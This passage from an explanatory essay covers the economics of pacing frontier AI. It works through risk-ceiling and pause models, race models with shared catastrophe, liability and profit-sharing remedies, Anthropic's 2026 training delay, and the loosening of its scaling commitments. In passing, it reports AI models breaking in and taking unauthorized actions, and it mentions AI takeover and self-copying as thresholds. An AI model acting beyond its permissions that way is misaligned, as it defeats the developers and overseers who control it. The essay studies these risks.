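Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a lab that put all its computing power into safety for 30 months would never develop anything. Gan therefore adds a plan in which the lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. The scenario assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by then the lab has four times as much. Capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety.

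This plan keeps both promises if safety research reaches 0.69 of its fitted productivity. Gan's results do not settle whether any plan can keep them between 0.57 and 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development in the fitted scenario. The plan forgoes 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss comes early, because customers receive no AI services for the first two and a half years.

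The table compares this plan with two cheaper ones. A productivity of 1 is the fitted value.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at 1 | None | None | 75% at 1 |
| 12 months of safety research, then 87.5% of computing power for safety | 0.69 | All | 13% | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 |
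| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% at 1 |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1 | About half | 4.1% | 8% at 1 |

Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce costs substantially. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted productivity, it could choose the plan in the last row, which costs less than a third as much over five years as the plan that allows for 0.69.

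The problem is easier for people who think the danger is smaller. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final model's hazard would be about four times the ceiling. The minimum learning time would fall to about six months, and the minimum productivity to about 0.21. Gan instead lowers the ceiling along with the risk, which leaves the minimum productivity unchanged. With a shorter lead that let the regulator allow only six months of delay, the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72.

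The plan also depends on early safety research being useful for later models. If half of that knowledge were obsolete by the end of the period, the 12-month plan would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. The same problem of poor fit makes any early precaution less attractive. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that someone can measure the hazard, which may be harder than anything in the calculation.

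### When another month of delay pays

To decide when a lab should pause, Gan uses a condition from earlier work by Damon Binder and Nick Bostrom. Another month of delay reduces the risk if

m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge the lab gains in a month, A is the total remaining hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running while the lab waits. The condition assumes that after waiting, the lab resumes the path it would have followed anyway.

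At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, w is 0.00235 and A is 1.386, the total hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A month's delay therefore removes

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

or about 8 percent of the total hazard. The gain shrinks as development continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. Moving the computing power for capability research into safety makes the lab learn about twice as fast, but extends the useful period only to month 16.7.

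A later pause might be more useful. Gan notes that Amodei believes current models have already made safety research much more productive, and stronger models might help even more. Later findings also have less time to go out of date. The next table shows the results of a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

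| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

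Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, a lab that pauses at once gives up only three percentage points. A lab that plans to wait could lose much more if it misjudges how far along it is, because so much of the danger comes at the end.

A ceiling on monthly hazard can limit when a pause can start. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, no start date for this pause keeps the hazard below the scenario's ceiling. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the lab does not gain enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. A lab that needs nine months to organise a pause would have to begin organising it before month 7, when most of the danger is still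 ahead.

A pause can help a little even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But this assumes the step hazard depends only on the size of each step. If rapid progress is itself dangerous, the burst of development after a pause could cancel the benefit. AI researchers call this an overhang, and the AI Futures Project warns that it could follow an international agreement that left computing power unused.

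### Limiting computing power or limiting risk

The idea of a risk ceiling comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, who listed four ways for the US government to slow development:

- It could order a temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
- It could require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for customers, such as 70 percent, and another for published safety research, such as 25 percent.
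- It could make companies wait, perhaps nine months, before using a new model for AI research.
- It could limit the risk itself, for instance to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors to enforce the limit.

They thought the limit on risk would be ideal if the government could carry it out well, but would take longer to prepare. By the end of November, the AI Futures Project's blog carried arguments against relying on risk assessment for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows where the edge is. Westover adds that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to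 rely on personal judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue.

The group now favors limits on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check the figures. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more lasting.

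In Gan's model, a limit on computing power fixes how late each capability arrives, and the risk then depends on how well safety research goes. Under a limit on risk, the delay depends on the research instead. The risk limit that requires 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity of safety research requires 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. A government that can accept only one year of delay would have to give up the limit in either of the last two cases.

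Gan also tested the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares of computing power lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moved capability research into safety lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points, but raised it by 24 in one version. Making companies wait before using new models for research changed the chance by anywhere from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. This rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models already in use are most dangerous.

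### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has tried a small unilateral slowdown. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its models' alignment and the security of its weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

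Anthropic had earlier paused some of its training in response to the break-ins by its models. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the November delay, so it is closer to a precaution taken before the trigger. But it did follow a different kind of warning a few weeks earlier, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with much of the increase coming from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

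Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run may postpone the danger very little, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

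The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it throughout the period of rapid progress, though for now the company calls it an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The next table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
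| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. This figure and the estimate of two to three days could both be right. Anthropic's next model may be six weeks late, while continued research allows later and more dangerous models to arrive almost on time. In that case, Anthropic would give up a good part of its commercial lead to delay the more dangerous models by only a few days.

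In Gan's scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, two and a half extra days at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point, and six weeks would lower it by about four points. These figures are only illustrations, because the scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. They also leave out the benefit of moving more than 100 people to safety work. That benefit does not depend on postponing anything and may be the most valuable part of the decision.

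The dispute about days and weeks reflects a larger one about how much time safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Amodei also expects that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff will push other companies to copy it, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

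Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, the United States should resume research, but only as fast as it had to.

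In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the best practices in Amodei's race are "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay ahead.

Much of this disagreement is about how productive safety research is. If Gan's fitted value is right, a year of delay is enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling, and even six weeks of concentrated work is worth having. If the true value is a quarter of that, staying below the ceiling requires more than four years of delay, and Lifland is right that no country with a one-year lead could wait that long. Amodei and Lifland can both give reasons for their views, but neither has a measurement of how productive the research is.

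Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. A longer delay would allow more time for safety work, but Anthropic would also lose more of its lead if other companies carried on.

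## How rivals change the value of waiting

The owner of the widget factory had no rival during the year of waiting, but Anthropic could lose part of its lead by delaying.

### A rival that can build first

Suppose a rival might build an identical factory during that year, and the market has room for only one. Building now is still worth 600 dollars, but waiting is worth 773 only if the rival stays out. If the rival builds with probability h, waiting is worth (1 − h) × 773, which is less than 600 when h is above about 22 percent.

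If two rival firms would each ideally build in five years, either can take the whole market by building slightly earlier than the other, which gives the other a reason to build earlier still. This process, which economists call preemption, stops only when being first is worth no more than being second.

In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) find that preemption reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. The first firm invests when it is indifferent between leading and following, rather than when investing would be most profitable. More uncertainty makes a firm with no rivals wait longer, but in this two-firm model it can bring the first investment forward.

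Rivalry can lead firms to wait rather than rush. In 2002 Helen Weeds modelled two firms with competing research projects and found that both may hold back if the returns are uncertain enough. She compared them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. In 2003 Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort studied the same conflict between winning a monopoly and avoiding the cost of a failed technology. In both models, a firm that invests badly loses at most what it spent.

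### When both sides bear the disaster

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, removes that limit on losses. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability a the AI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D, no matter who deployed it. The expected payoffs are

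Leader: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I

Follower: SaV − (1 − a)D

A player prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − a)D, is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)a)

But the leader makes a profit only if its own payoff is above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − a)D) / ((1 − S)a)

Suppose the follower gets nothing, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and the disaster would cost each player 10. The players race to deploy once the prize is above 1.25, although deployment pays only above 3.75. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is 2, for example, the payoffs are

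Leader: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4

Follower: −0.2 × 10 = −2

Each player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting the other do it. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything.

Doubling the loss from the disaster to 20 raises the second threshold to 6.25 and leaves the first at 1.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which the players race at a loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a country can avoid the war by not striking first.

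The model's two thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and leave out the value of the option to wait, although Tan presents it as a real options model. Waiting does have a benefit in the model, since the AI becomes safer with more research, but the players cannot get that benefit because each expects the other to deploy first.

### If holding back might change something

The cost of the disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy when the player holds back. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability x, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both players get zero. Holding back then has an expected cost of x(1 − a)D. If the follower gets no share, deploying is better when

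V > (I + (1 − x)(1 − a)D) / a

The table applies this formula to the example and gives the prize above which a player deploys.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 251.25 |

In the first row, the size of the disaster makes no difference. In the second, holding back has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the disaster, yet a very large disaster raises the threshold about twentyfold. Tan's result is therefore least reliable for the largest disasters, unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Holding back would be worth even more if the players could deploy a safer AI later.

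Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that two players can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the study describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. They disagree largely about x. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, also questions whether countries must race, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

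The cancellation depends less on the assumption that the players are alike. One country may have more to lose than the other, but each country's loss still drops out if it is the same whether that country leads or follows. A belief that one side's AI is safer does change the result.

### Thinking oneself safer than the rival

Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 percent. With a disaster cost of 10, deploying first now reduces the expected damage by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It lowers the prize at which the developer deploys from 1.25 to

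(1 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.625

If the disaster would cost 20, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both developers may reason this way, although at most one of them can be right that it is the safer one.

Tan also uses the model to argue that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is, would not stop the race. It would raise the players' estimates of D, but a higher D either has no effect on a player's decision or, if the player thinks it is safer than its rivals, makes it deploy sooner. In this view, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability.

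This conclusion also holds only if the rival is nearly certain to deploy. In the example with 80 and 75 percent, a larger disaster makes the developer more cautious if it thinks the rival is less than 80 percent likely to deploy anyway. A warning that visibly frightens both sides can lower that probability.

The events of 2026 give some support to this more hopeful view. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls after the break-ins by their models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called for slower development in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. But no leading company stopped building stronger models, and none gave up a prize as large as the one in Tan's model.

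### Does the winner take everything?

So far, companies that come second in AI have kept customers and often caught up within months. Tan assumes that AGI will instead give the leader lasting military and economic dominance. Nobody can test that assumption yet, but a much smaller advantage may be enough to make rivals rush.

In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two firms whose AI improves the longer they work on it. The first to release gets more than half the market. Suppose its share is 60 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent a year, and the model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is perfect. A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. With a rival, the first release would come after about 0.7 years according to Qi's formula, at a quality of 0.51.

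Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can correct this, because a firm gains nothing by finishing early if it isn't allowed to release the model. Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period would backfire if firms had to stop improving a model when they submitted it for review, because they would submit earlier to keep their place in the queue. This does not seem to follow from the payoffs in the paper. A delay that applies to every firm reduces the value of leading and following by the same percentage, so firms should submit when they would have without it. The public would get the same model later, which helps only if somebody uses the review to find and fix faults.

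Being behind in a race may also affect behavior in ways that a model with identical players misses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's position in the race and their opponent's behavior influenced how often they chose unsafe development. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and the unsafe choice put only the player's own payoff at risk.

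### Races that danger can slow

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a conclusion close to Tan's in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In two other models from 2026, greater danger can slow a race because each firm can respond to what the other does.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they stop for good. While either firm is advancing, disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but a firm that has stopped still earns some profit.

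Suppose each firm can see at once when the other stops. Eventually the danger grows so large that a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival stood still and left it free to pull ahead. From then on, a firm that stops knows that its rival will stop too. Neither therefore goes beyond that point. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.8, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^(0.4t). Both firms stop by

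ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5

units of time. If the hazard is twice as high throughout, they stop by about 1.7. In Tan's model, doubling the cost of the disaster did not delay deployment at all.

The result depends on each firm being able to see its rival stop. If firms learn this slowly enough, a firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. In that equilibrium, disaster is certain. Learning sooner removes the equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer to stop second.

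In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster can strike only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own technology, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. For a constant hazard, the results for two firms that start level with safety research are:

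- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown to the speed of safety research.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both slowing down and racing can be equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, slowing down is an equilibrium but racing at full speed regardless is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90 percent of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes cooperation possible at lower levels of danger. But if the firms start too far ahead of safety research, they may race even when the danger is high, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long and their existing technology would remain dangerous in the meantime.

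### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of restraint using the scenario from Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings. Three labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three are level. Because the leader may still lose, second place has some value.

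| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule below | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs compete, but speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the three labs together | 69 months | 6% |

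When one lab slows down, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what it would if it bound every lab. That is far from nothing, as Tan's model would have it, but the restrained lab gives up most of its chance at the prize.

The gap between racing and coordination comes from how each lab values a month of delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which is enough to offset the cost of receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 0.083, because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds and the reduction must also make up for its lower chance of winning.

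Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong it actually is. The model also holds each lab's safety effort fixed and lets labs choose only one pace for the whole period, so they cannot slow down when they see a rival do so.

### Making the leader liable

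One way to restore the value of waiting is to impose a cost that only the leader bears. If the leader must pay P when its AI turns out to be unsafe, this payment does not cancel out. With no share for the follower, the players race once the prize is above

(I + (1 − a)P) / a

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, the December draft of the same paper, gives a formula for the liability that would stop the players from deploying at a loss:

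P ≥ S × (I + (1 − a)D) / (1 − S)

This formula is wrong. When the follower gets nothing, S is zero and the required liability is also zero, which would leave the players racing from 1.25 as before. Setting the draft's own two thresholds equal gives

I + (1 − a)P ≥ I + (1 − a)D

and therefore P ≥ D. In the example, a liability of 10 raises the racing threshold to 3.75, where deployment begins to pay.

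The May 2026 version no longer contains the faulty formula. It requires a liability of 2D because it has a stricter goal, which is that the two players together should not lose. Their combined payoff is positive only if the prize is above

(1 + 2 × 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 = 6.25

A liability of 20 raises the racing threshold to exactly that level. The leader has to pay for its own loss as well as its rival's because it ignores both in the race. If the disaster would also harm people outside the race, the liability should include their losses.

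Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an existential one there might be no court to enforce payment. Tan therefore proposes that the leader deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The leader pays the liability in the formula, by contrast, only if the AI is unsafe. A certain loss of 4 deters the leader as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 20, so the deposit could be much smaller than 2D.

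The required deposit could still be too large. If the disaster would cost each player 1,000, the deposit would have to be 400 times the cost of deployment. A smaller deposit would raise the threshold part of the way. Enforcement is also easier against a company than against a country, which may not let anyone hold its money.

### Sharing the prize

Players have less reason to race if the loser also benefits. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits from AGI. The share that closes the gap is

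S = (1 − a)D / (I + 2(1 − a)D)

which is 40 percent in the example. A smaller share achieves much less. Giving the follower 20 percent raises the racing threshold only from 1.25 to 2.08. If the disaster would cost 20, the required share is 44 percent, and it approaches one half as the disaster grows.

In Qi's model, firms still rushed when the second to release kept 40 percent of the market, so this figure does not apply to every race. The promise to the follower is also hard to enforce once the leader has won. If AGI brings the dominance that Tan assumes, the follower may have no way to claim its share.

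Gan instead describes sharing the technology during the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole increase in danger that its research caused. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use the findings they did publish.

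*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to fund safety research. Better safety narrows the gap between the prize that justifies racing and the larger prize that justifies deployment. In the example, raising the chance of safe AI from 80 to 90 percent lowers the deployment threshold from 3.75 to 2.22, but the racing threshold only from 1.25 to 1.11. A player that fears losing everything may still refuse to fund a scheme that its rival can leave.

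### Knowing what the rival is doing

Verification can restore the value of waiting if it shows that the rival cannot deploy for some time. If the prize is again 2 and a year of safety research halves the chance of disaster, the leader's expected payoff, ignoring discounting, changes as follows.

| When the leader deploys | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 20% | −1.4 |
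| After one year | 10% | −0.2 |
| After two years | 5% | 0.4 |

A developer that knows it has two years should use them. Tan warns, however, that verification could cause a sprint at the end, because a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out a less safe system of its own to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize. This problem is smaller for Fudenberg and Koh's firms because the one that falls behind still earns a profit.

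Verification also has to be fast. Companies can see their rivals' released models, but not the stronger ones those rivals may be using internally. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company can hide its progress for a fixed time before release. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, cooperation is sustainable with a lag of up to 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and up to 0.61 if the hazard is 0.9. When the danger is smaller, the companies need to detect cheating sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside the companies and report on their unreleased models.

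The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a step towards outside checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish the audit results, so a company may learn little about whether its rivals are holding back.

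The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. In Gan's scenario, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs cancel part of the benefit by speeding up, because the accord doesn't reduce what they gain from being first. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

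## Whether a commitment is kept when its trigger is reached

The earlier calculations assumed that a developer that waits for a trigger will take the promised precaution once the trigger fires. Waiting is much more expensive if it may not. Suppose the developer follows through with probability k. The average cost of waiting is then

k[p + (1 − p)q]C + pD[1 − k(1 − F(R))]

The first part is the cost of the precaution, which the developer pays only if it keeps its promise. The second part is the expected harm. The developer avoids the harm from a real danger only if it keeps its promise and finishes the precaution in time. The probability that it does both is k(1 − F(R)).

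The table applies this to the running example, in which the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, the precaution costs 10 and the loss would be 1,000.

| Chance of follow-through | Wait | Prepare, then act at the trigger | Act now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 24.9 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 98% | 26.4 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 90% | 32.4 | 17.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 55.2 | 10 |
| 0% | 100 | 102 | 10 |

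Preparing is better than acting now only if k, the probability that the developer follows through, is above 98 percent. Even if every warning came early enough, waiting would be better than acting now only if k were above about 93 percent. The threshold is lower for smaller dangers. If the loss is 200 instead of 1,000 and the response takes the usual six months, waiting is better than acting now if k is above about 78 percent.

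### What a genuine option requires

The owner of a share option has no trouble following through. Adner and Levinthal (2004) give two reasons in *What Is Not a Real Option*. The owner's actions don't affect the share's value, and everyone can see its market price. The option's expiry date also forces a decision.

A firm may put a little money into a new technology, planning to stop if the results disappoint. Adner and Levinthal argue that this plan limits the firm's losses only if the firm really will stop, so spending the money in stages is not enough by itself.

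Stopping a project is difficult because nobody can prove that it will never succeed. Engineers who miss a target might have hit it with more time, and a product that one group of customers rejects might appeal to another. A project's managers also tend to see more promise in it than the executives above them do, partly because the managers' careers depend on it. People at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving.

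Adner and Levinthal conclude that, to stay flexible about stopping, a firm has to fix in advance of its first investment what counts as failure, which changes of direction it will allow and when it will decide whether to stop. A promise to pause AI development meets these requirements poorly.

| Condition | Share option | Promise to pause at a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The holder cannot change what the option is worth | Met | Not met, because the developer's own research changes both the danger and the safeguards |
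| A clear signal that the holder does not control | The market price | The developer usually designs, runs and interprets the tests |
| Possible responses known at the start | Buy or do not buy | Partly known, since developers have left the safeguards for later models vague |
| A date for the decision | The expiry date | Usually none |

A developer that would rather not pause can always argue for one more test or a slightly different safeguard.

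Adner and Levinthal also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself in this way. Executives can hold a project team to a deadline, but a firm has much more difficulty committing its own leaders to a narrow set of responses, because they may have good reasons to change their minds when the time comes.

### Whether the developer will still want to act

In the running example, the chance that the danger is real rises from 10 to 36 percent when the trigger fires. A precaution that takes six months will be ready in time 78 percent of the time, so it prevents an average loss of

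0.36 × 0.78 × 1,000 ≈ 278

Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 278 for it. A developer that bears only 5 percent of the loss gains about 14. It will still pay 10 for a set of filters, but it won't accept a long pause that costs it 100. If breaking the promise would also cost the developer B, in lost staff, customers or reputation, it will keep the promise when

C < 14 + B

The developer would install the filters without any penalty, but it would pause only if the penalty for not pausing were at least 86. A developer's record of installing affordable safeguards is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an expensive pause.

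Rivals make the problem worse. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm whatever this developer does. The precaution then prevents only a tenth as much expected harm, which is worth about 28 to society and 1.4 to the developer, so a pause that costs 100 would be a mistake even for society. This is a serious argument for letting a developer out of its promise when others race ahead. But the developer makes the 90 percent estimate itself, and a high estimate releases it from the pause.

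### Learning and escaping

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow objected to fixing the rules in advance, because such rules rest on what a firm knows at the start. The firm can't predict what it will learn from the project, so the right conditions for stopping may change as it learns. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics treated this as a practical detail and ignored the trade-off involved in stopping projects efficiently.

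In the running example, suppose the freedom to revise its promise lets a developer recognise every false alarm. This reduces the average loss by 1.8. But if the same freedom also leads the developer to drop the precaution in some cases where the danger is real, each percentage point of those cases in which it does so adds about 0.77 to the average loss. The freedom therefore reduces the average loss overall only if the developer drops the precaution in fewer than about 2.3 percent of the cases where the danger is real.

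The limit is higher if the developer also learns which safeguard works. If the developer can replace a safeguard that would have stopped 90 percent of the harm with one that stops all of it, the developer can drop up to about 12 percent of the real cases before the freedom does more harm than good.

When a company weakens a commitment, it is often hard to tell whether it has learned something or is escaping an obligation. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require ASL-3 safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that called only for more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that these abilities did not need ASL-3 safeguards. That decision may well have been correct, but the company making it would have had to pay for the safeguards.

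Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed speed limit avoids this difficulty because the regulator never has a reason to replace it. But whoever promises to pause may have strong reasons to replace that promise when the pause is due.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It refused to excuse its models by pointing to other companies' equally dangerous ones. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to British policymakers, the company called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

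In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how an exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grew. Under the first version, in 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

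| Date | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Widened the exception, and dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its tests and its thresholds |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause |
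| April 2026 | Made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit |
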